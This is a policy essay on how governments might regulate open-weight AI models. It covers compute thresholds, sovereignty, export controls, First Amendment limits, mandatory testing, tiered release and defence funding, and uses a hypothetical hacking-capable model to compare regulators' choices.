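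The second version uses about 6% more computing and would probably be very slightly better, yet its developer has many more duties. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are great enough.

The count also includes later training. If the developer trained Alder on 16 trillion tokens and then used 5 × 10^23 calculations training it to hack, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. Including later training is sensible, given that Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to it. A hospital that fine-tunes Alder for its own patients does not normally become responsible for the whole model. Under the guidelines, that happens only if the hospital uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

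The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 calculations, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Chinese one. The EU would therefore presume that these models pose systemic risk, while in China they fall below the computing threshold. Some still exceed China's second threshold, which is based on the number of weights. Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they need little computing for their size.

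Computing power is only a proxy for danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes using a rigorous risk assessment instead to decide how open a model should be. An assessment would measure the danger itself, but developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed a computing threshold. The two approaches are partly compatible, because the EU's AI Act uses the threshold to decide which developers must assess risk. The Act does not forbid publishing weights, even for models above the threshold.

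### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

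This changes little for developers of small open models, because there are few duties to enforce against them. The duty to test large models before release is probably more important than later enforcement powers and incident reports, because nobody can recall released copies or monitor their use.

A developer could respond by excluding Europe from its licence. Since 2024, Meta has not licensed its Llama models that handle images to companies based in the EU. If a European company builds an excluded model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines may treat that company as the model's supplier, which could make a small software firm responsible for testing a model it did not train. Enforcement had been under way for only four months by early December, so it is too soon to know whether it will drive open models out of Europe or persuade their developers to test more.

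### Who can switch the model off?

Others shared President Macron's concern, voiced in June 2026, about models that the US government could switch off overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that South Korea had launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and that one participant, Sung Kim of the start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that one former official at a discussion in Washington in June expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

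The sovereignty argument for open weights is that a country with a model's weights and the computers to run it can keep using the model whatever happens to its relations with the supplier. A defence ministry would want this for security, because an adversary or an angry ally could otherwise shut down part of its work. A health ministry would want it as a public benefit, because hospitals could keep patients' data in the country, adapt the model to the local language and avoid being tied to one seller. The two ministries could agree on the same purchase without settling whether security or public benefit should come first.

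Many governments already build on published weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Seventeen were built from scratch, 19 were built on an existing open-weight model, and four used both approaches, so more than half of the 40 relied at least partly on somebody else's weights.

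Some countries' national models rely on Chinese ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, was built on DeepSeek V3, which people discovered from Rakuten AI's configuration files. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

Mistral offers European governments an alternative to American and Chinese developers. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows commercial use, although it had kept another model, Medium 3, closed that year. A French ministry can run Large 3 on its own computers. But Mistral trained the model on Nvidia chips, so this option still depends on American hardware.

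### What a foreign open model leaves behind

Suppose a tax office downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers. Neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch it off. The office still needs chips, which probably come from an American company, and engineers who can maintain the system. It also can't fully check what Alibaba trained the model to do. In two years the office will want a better model, but by then Alibaba may no longer publish its best models, or may need a licence that Beijing has stopped granting. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would only replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

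Lawfare compares the use of Chinese AI models with the telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies supplied cheaply to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. An AI model is easier to replace than a network, but less so if the country also buys Chinese chips, cloud services and training for its engineers, because it would then have to change much of the rest too.

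International bodies offer little protection against this. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China, held a meeting on digital and AI policy in July 2026, while China was chair. APEC works by consensus and its statements don't bind its members, so it can't guarantee anyone a supply of models. In the same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China's Commerce Ministry has since promised to make technology exports easier among the organization's members. That may help countries with little money to spend on AI, but it also gives China a benefit it can withhold from others.

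A government that cares only about its own control doesn't need a model's weights to be public. It could buy a private copy, which would protect it equally well against being cut off without giving the model to criminals. But under the rules written by the two main suppliers, the United States and China, a private copy would be legally harder to get than a published model. The unenforced American export rule of January 2025 covers closed weights but exempts published ones. China's draft rules would promise an automatic licence for publishing a covered model but not for supplying it privately to a foreign ministry.

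## Which rules could serve both aims?

Under the American and Chinese export rules as written, a ministry that only wants protection against being cut off has a reason to prefer a published model to a private copy. Lawmakers are more likely to notice such side effects if they ask whose conduct a rule changes, what harm it prevents, what benefit it takes away, and whether anyone can enforce it once copies exist abroad.

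| Instrument | Whose conduct it changes | Harm it prevents | Benefit it costs | Enforceable once copies exist abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Law-abiding developers, hosts and users | Some casual misuse | Most of the savings, privacy and research | Hardly |
| Licence or mandatory test | Developers of the most capable models | Release of a model with known dangers | Time, testing costs and some withheld models | Only for models not yet published |
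| Tiered release | The same developers and their approved users | Misuse while defenders prepare | Open access during the wait | Until an equal model appears |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers, cloud companies and foreign developers | Training of stronger models abroad | Chip sales and some cheap foreign models | Yes, for future models |
| Duties on hosts and API providers | Companies that run models for others | Misuse through rented services | Some privacy and convenience | At home, but not on private machines |
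| Limits on named foreign models | Public agencies and lawful businesses | Dependence and hidden faults | Cheap models and choice | Mostly within government |
| Public spending | Whoever accepts the money | Attacks on unrepaired systems | Taxpayers' money | It doesn't depend on controlling copies |

Three measures probably come closest to serving both aims: tests for the few most capable models, a power to delay their release for a short time, and public money for defences, while a general ban serves those aims worst.

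### A general ban, or a licence

A ban on open weights would mainly affect people who obey it, because criminals could keep using the copies they have and download new ones from abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to a version improved by an American start-up or a derivative hosted in Europe. It also cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies, who feared that a ban would "entrench incumbents". Nearly half of the founders in a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products.

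A supporter of a ban could reply that the first really dangerous open-weight model might come from a domestic developer, whom the law can reach. That is a good argument for a power to stop particular releases, but a licence required only for the most capable models would provide that power without restricting anyone else.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American government's June order against Anthropic the worst version of a licensing regime. Officials acted on a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold of danger, and they intervened only after customers had begun to rely on the model. The article still supports giving the government power to block a truly dangerous model, under a law written for the purpose.

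*Responsibility follows control* would let officials block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Other rules would apply to whoever controls the relevant decision, such as the company that builds a model into a product. The essay accepts that the best argument for restricting open weights is that a release cannot be undone, but it calls for extraordinary evidence before anyone acts on that argument. A security official would object that such evidence may arrive only after publication. This dispute is again about the burden of proof, and US courts may settle part of it.

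### Are weights speech?

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance, and presume them unconstitutional. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

The closest precedent concerns encryption in the 1990s. Lawfare describes how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and a paper about it. When the department refused, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech.

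People can read source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing. A law could therefore restrict them because of what they do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

Others think that AI deserves strong protection. Another contributor to Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Barthold (2026) defends AI outputs in *AI + 1A*, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. His argument is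 stronger for a model's outputs than for its weights, which a court could treat as a tool even if it protected the outputs.

There is also a middle position. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, because the law punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* sets out the court's four conditions for restricting conduct that also expresses something:

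1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, applies the test to AI agents, but it can also be applied to model weights. Suppose that, to protect hospitals, the government blocks the release of Alder, the hypothetical model that finds flaws in old software. The first three conditions look easy to meet. The fourth would be harder, because a permanent ban goes too far if hospitals could repair their systems in six months. If officials instead blocked Alder because they disliked its political answers, the ban would fail the third condition.

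Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licence for them should carry First Amendment protections regardless. That seems wise, because a scheme without them could collapse in its first lawsuit. American case law on permits and film censorship suggests what the protections would include:

- clear published standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike a developer
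- a short deadline for the decision
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal
- prompt review by a court

The June order, with its unpublished letter and 90-minute deadline, met hardly any of these standards.

A security official could object that the third safeguard defeats the purpose of a licence, since current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. One answer is to let the government delay a release for a short, fixed period while it gathers evidence, and to let a judge examine secret evidence in private. The developer would have to wait some weeks, but the government couldn't block a model indefinitely just because doubts remained.

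Disclosure rules raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test case. A rule that requires companies to give a regulator factual test results is probably easier to defend than one that requires them to tell the public their own models are dangerous.

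### Testing every sufficiently capable model

In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed three measures. First, the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Second, it should act against industrial-scale distillation. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

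Only the third measure deals directly with misuse. It also requires tests to show that open weights are more dangerous, rather than assuming it, so an official who sees open weights as a public benefit could accept it more readily than a rule that singles out open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar view. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

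Treating open and closed models equally still requires different tests. Evaluators can test a closed model with its filters on if the developer also protects the weights from theft. They need to test an open-weight model without filters and after skilled fine-tuning, because somebody will alter it that way.

The tests also need consequences. The American programme is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. If a regulator could delay a release or require changes to the model, the developer would have a reason to take a bad result seriously.

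The most serious domestic objection is that large firms can bear the cost of testing more easily than small ones. Suppose a full set of tests costs $3 million. That adds 1% to the spending of a laboratory that paid $300 million to train a model, but 50% to that of a start-up that paid $6 million to adapt someone else's. The law professor Nita Farahany reports that Daniel Ho suspects some calls for regulation protect profitable business models more than the public.

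An exemption for weaker models answers most of this objection. But the exemption can't depend only on a firm's size or computing budget, because later training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, and a small firm might do something similar. A regulator could instead require a cheap screening test, costing perhaps $20,000, and reserve the full tests for models that do well on it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill already before Congress, defines the models it covers by their capabilities. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi calls such thresholds tricky but in theory great.

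Capability thresholds still miss some harms. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the agency's 2024 report, notes that people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using models well below 10 billion weights, the minimum in its definition of a powerful model. No frontier test would catch those models, so rules against making and sharing such images would have to address this harm.

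Ho would rather have companies report actual harms as they occur, as drug makers do. This suits fraud and ordinary hacking, where many small incidents could reveal a pattern, but it would work poorly for biological risks. The first report might be of an epidemic, and nobody would have logs from a model run on a private computer.

### What if the foreign model is untested?

NTIA also warned that American restrictions would leave the risks in place if other capable countries did not restrict release too. For example, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model without borders. Delaying a domestic model protects very few people if an untested foreign model is just as capable.

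Amodei concedes that testing would work only if it were global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too. China's draft export controls show that foreign releases may not stay unregulated. But the draft promises an automatic licence for open release, so it serves more to keep Beijing in control than to test for safety.

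Even without an agreement, a domestic rule still protects people during the months when a domestic model is ahead of every published rival. A regulator can also test foreign models once they appear, as AISI and CAISI do, and tell defenders what to expect. The law could let the regulator delay a model's release only while no comparable weights are public. Once comparable weights are public, the regulator would publish its findings and let the release go ahead.

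### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. The institutes could also work with national security agencies to design tests based on secret information about threats. They would then turn sensitive findings into guidance for regulation and international cooperation without making critical weaknesses public.

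The developer would make a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to evidence for them. The outcome would decide the form of access:

- Most models could still have open weights.
- For a frontier model that exceeds a threshold but would be useful to science, credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules. The UK Biobank gives researchers access to medical data in this way.
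- Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they never receive the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Developers would have to pay for the checks, monitoring and computers. The Centre doesn't think licence terms can replace these controls, and it points to reports of Meta's models being used for military purposes that their licence forbade.

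The thresholds have to name a particular danger. The Centre compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the American National Academies and the other from the research organisation RAND. Both found that attackers would still need substantial expertise, but RAND sounded much more urgent. The Academies concentrated on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND mainly studied general language models. A single threshold for "biological risk" would conceal the difference between these two kinds of AI.

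Approved downloads can leak, so they make sense mainly for models whose leak officials could tolerate. A sandbox is safer for the rest, but users can't keep the model permanently or run it on a network without outside connections.

### Alder goes through the tiers

Suppose Alder is good at hacking but weak in biology. Its developer wants to publish the weights now, and a foreign company expects to publish a similar model in six months. The institute's limit for hacking is success on 20% of a set of attack tasks, and the best published model succeeds on 12%. Suppose also that a regulator makes the final decision.

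| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Security-first regulator | Benefit-first regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Short tests in both fields | Institute | Wants the biology test repeated after fine-tuning | Accepts the first low score |
| Worst-case test | Alder, fine-tuned by experts, completes 24% of attack tasks | Institute, with security agencies | Expects attackers to improve on 24% | Asks how many attackers can run an eight-chip server |
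| Safety case | Repair records, rival models, savings and uses | Regulator, advised by hospital and utility specialists | Wants the repairs nearly finished | Wants the cost of each month's delay counted |
| Access during the wait | Applicants' identity and security | Regulator | Sandbox only | Private copies for hospitals |
| Review | Repairs completed and news of the foreign model | Regulator, with appeal to a court | Publishes after six months | Publishes after three |

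Alder passes in biology even after fine-tuning, but this can't offset its result in hacking. The scheme has to rate each model by its most dangerous ability, because averaging the two fields would make Alder look harmless.

The regulators first disagree about the hospitals, which can't use a sandbox run by the developer because patient notes may not leave their network. If 40 hospitals receive private copies and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. With 200 hospitals, it is 87%. The benefit-first regulator might accept a 33% risk but probably not an 87% one. The security-first regulator would accept neither, though she might agree to a version of Alder without its hacking ability, if anyone could make one.

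They disagree more about the release date. Suppose 1,000 hospitals and utilities run the vulnerable software and 150 of them repair it each month. After three months, 550 are still exposed, and after six months, 100 are. The benefit-first regulator thinks three more months of higher prices and missing tools would do too much harm. The security-first regulator won't expose 550 organisations three months before the foreign release would. Both can cite the same repair records, and Commey's results give them a reason to watch those records, since a head start works only if defenders finish repairs in time.

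A temporary restriction could become permanent if the required evidence never appears. The law could prevent this by making each delay expire unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons. That would put the burden on the developer at first and shift it to the government over time. This might not completely satisfy either regulator, but it fits the safeguards that American courts would probably want.

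### Chips, services and hosts

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the places that something has to pass through and where a government can stop it. Chips, closed weights, hosted services and public downloads differ a good deal in how easily a government can stop them at such a point.

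Controls on chips are the most promising rules, because training needs many chips and few companies can make the best ones. Amodei considers these controls the most efficient way to keep China from building more powerful models than the United States. He says they also reduce misuse indirectly, by making it harder to train dangerous models where American law does not apply.

Chip controls may slow Chinese models down but also make them more open, because the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese laboratories publish weights. Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when innovation is spread around the world. That objection is fair if the controls are meant to secure permanent leadership. It matters less if defenders use the time and the government enforces the controls consistently. In January 2026, American officials reopened a route for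 sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China while Congress considered restricting remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as mixed signals.

Controls on closed weights help against theft and transfer. An American rule issued in January 2025, but not enforced, required a licence to export closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

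Hosted services are harder to fit into export law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the law was designed for things that cross borders, but foreigners use a hosted model over the internet while its weights stay in the United States. Just Security raises the related problem that a foreign adversary may get dangerous text or code from a model without holding its weights.

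A separate law could do this more precisely by making providers identify high-risk customers and watch for attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* favours focusing on cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring, because that is where people use AI. Stout, who works at the center, also thinks firms providing access are often best placed to act. These duties could cover open-weight models too, because many users rent access to the largest ones from hosts. They would not reach users with their own chips or customers of foreign hosts. Customers would also lose some privacy unless the law limited monitoring to particular signs of attack.

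Public downloads are the worst place to put a control. According to Just Security, attempts to restrict some people's access to open models would probably be porous and ineffective. To enforce such a restriction, a website would have to check everyone who downloads the model, which would then no longer be open.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a laboratory that needed a licence to discuss dangerous test results with a foreign expert might skip the discussion.

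Amodei's measure against distillation also works through API providers, which could share information about suspicious accounts, while the government could punish organised fraud. He says distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the limits on chips and come within a few months of the American frontier. The companies that defended open weights in July also accept targeted legal rules against distillation, so this is one of the few measures with support on both sides. It would harm researchers and small developers if providers treated all heavy use as theft. It would slow some open-weight developers behind the frontier, but it would not make the models they publish any safer.

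### Limits on named foreign models

A government can refuse to buy particular foreign models for its own systems. This reduces its dependence on a supplier that a rival government can influence, and limits the damage from faults the supplier may have trained into the model. The rule is cheap and fairly easy to enforce because it changes only the government's own conduct, but it does nothing to stop criminals from misusing the models.

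Host liability, a measure Washington considered, would reach further. If a cloud company were liable for any breach involving a Chinese model, a large host might buy insurance and raise its price, while a small one would probably drop the model. American businesses would then pay more or have fewer models to choose from, and attackers could run the same weights elsewhere.

Rules that name specific models are hard to apply because people keep building new models from the named ones. A rule against Qwen that ignored its derivatives would be easy to evade, and one that covered them would apply to more than 150,000 published models, including national models in friendly countries. The Atlantic Council proposes that rules "focus on conduct, not code". A hospital regulator could require every model in a critical system to pass the same security test, whatever its origin. A company that hosts model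 weights could have the same duties for American and Chinese models. These rules would take longer to write than a blacklist, but they would also catch a faulty American model.

Officials can fairly reply that tests may miss a hidden fault and that the supplier's government is relevant evidence. Those points are probably enough to exclude a model from a weapons system or an intelligence agency, but they are a weaker reason to stop a furniture shop from using one.

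### Public money

Governments could pay developers to publish safer models, as Hedlin suggests, or pay for defences against any model. Critics usually object that funding open models would help attackers at public expense and might favour companies with good lobbyists. Governments could meet much of this objection by paying only on delivery, and only for models that pass a test after fine-tuning.

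The Centre's paper suggests the less risky approach of helping people adopt existing open models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. A clinic without engineers may gain more from help with a published model than from a better model it can't install. Funding this help doesn't add to what attackers can download.

Funding for defence helps whether attackers use open, stolen or closed models. The Centre recommends national teams that track AI-written attack code and exchange warnings across borders, and joint exercises for cyber and biological emergencies. It also recommends tighter control of sensitive biological databases, laboratory equipment and the materials used to make weapons, since an attacker with perfect instructions still needs those materials.

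Zvi calls defenders having only the same model as attackers the bad scenario, though not the worst, because a sound policy would give defenders a better one. Part of the money should therefore fund early access to the best closed models for people outside the big software companies, and the staff who install patches.

The main objection is that defence may be too slow however much a government spends. The problem is most serious in biology, where vaccines take years, so spending can't replace a limit on releasing a model that enables an amateur to cause a pandemic. In cybersecurity, extra staff can make a difference within months. If the government in Alder's case paid for enough help to double the rate of repairs to 300 a month, only 100 of the 1,000 organisations would still be exposed after three months. The security-first regulator was willing to accept that number after six months, so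 she could agree to publish on her colleague's date.
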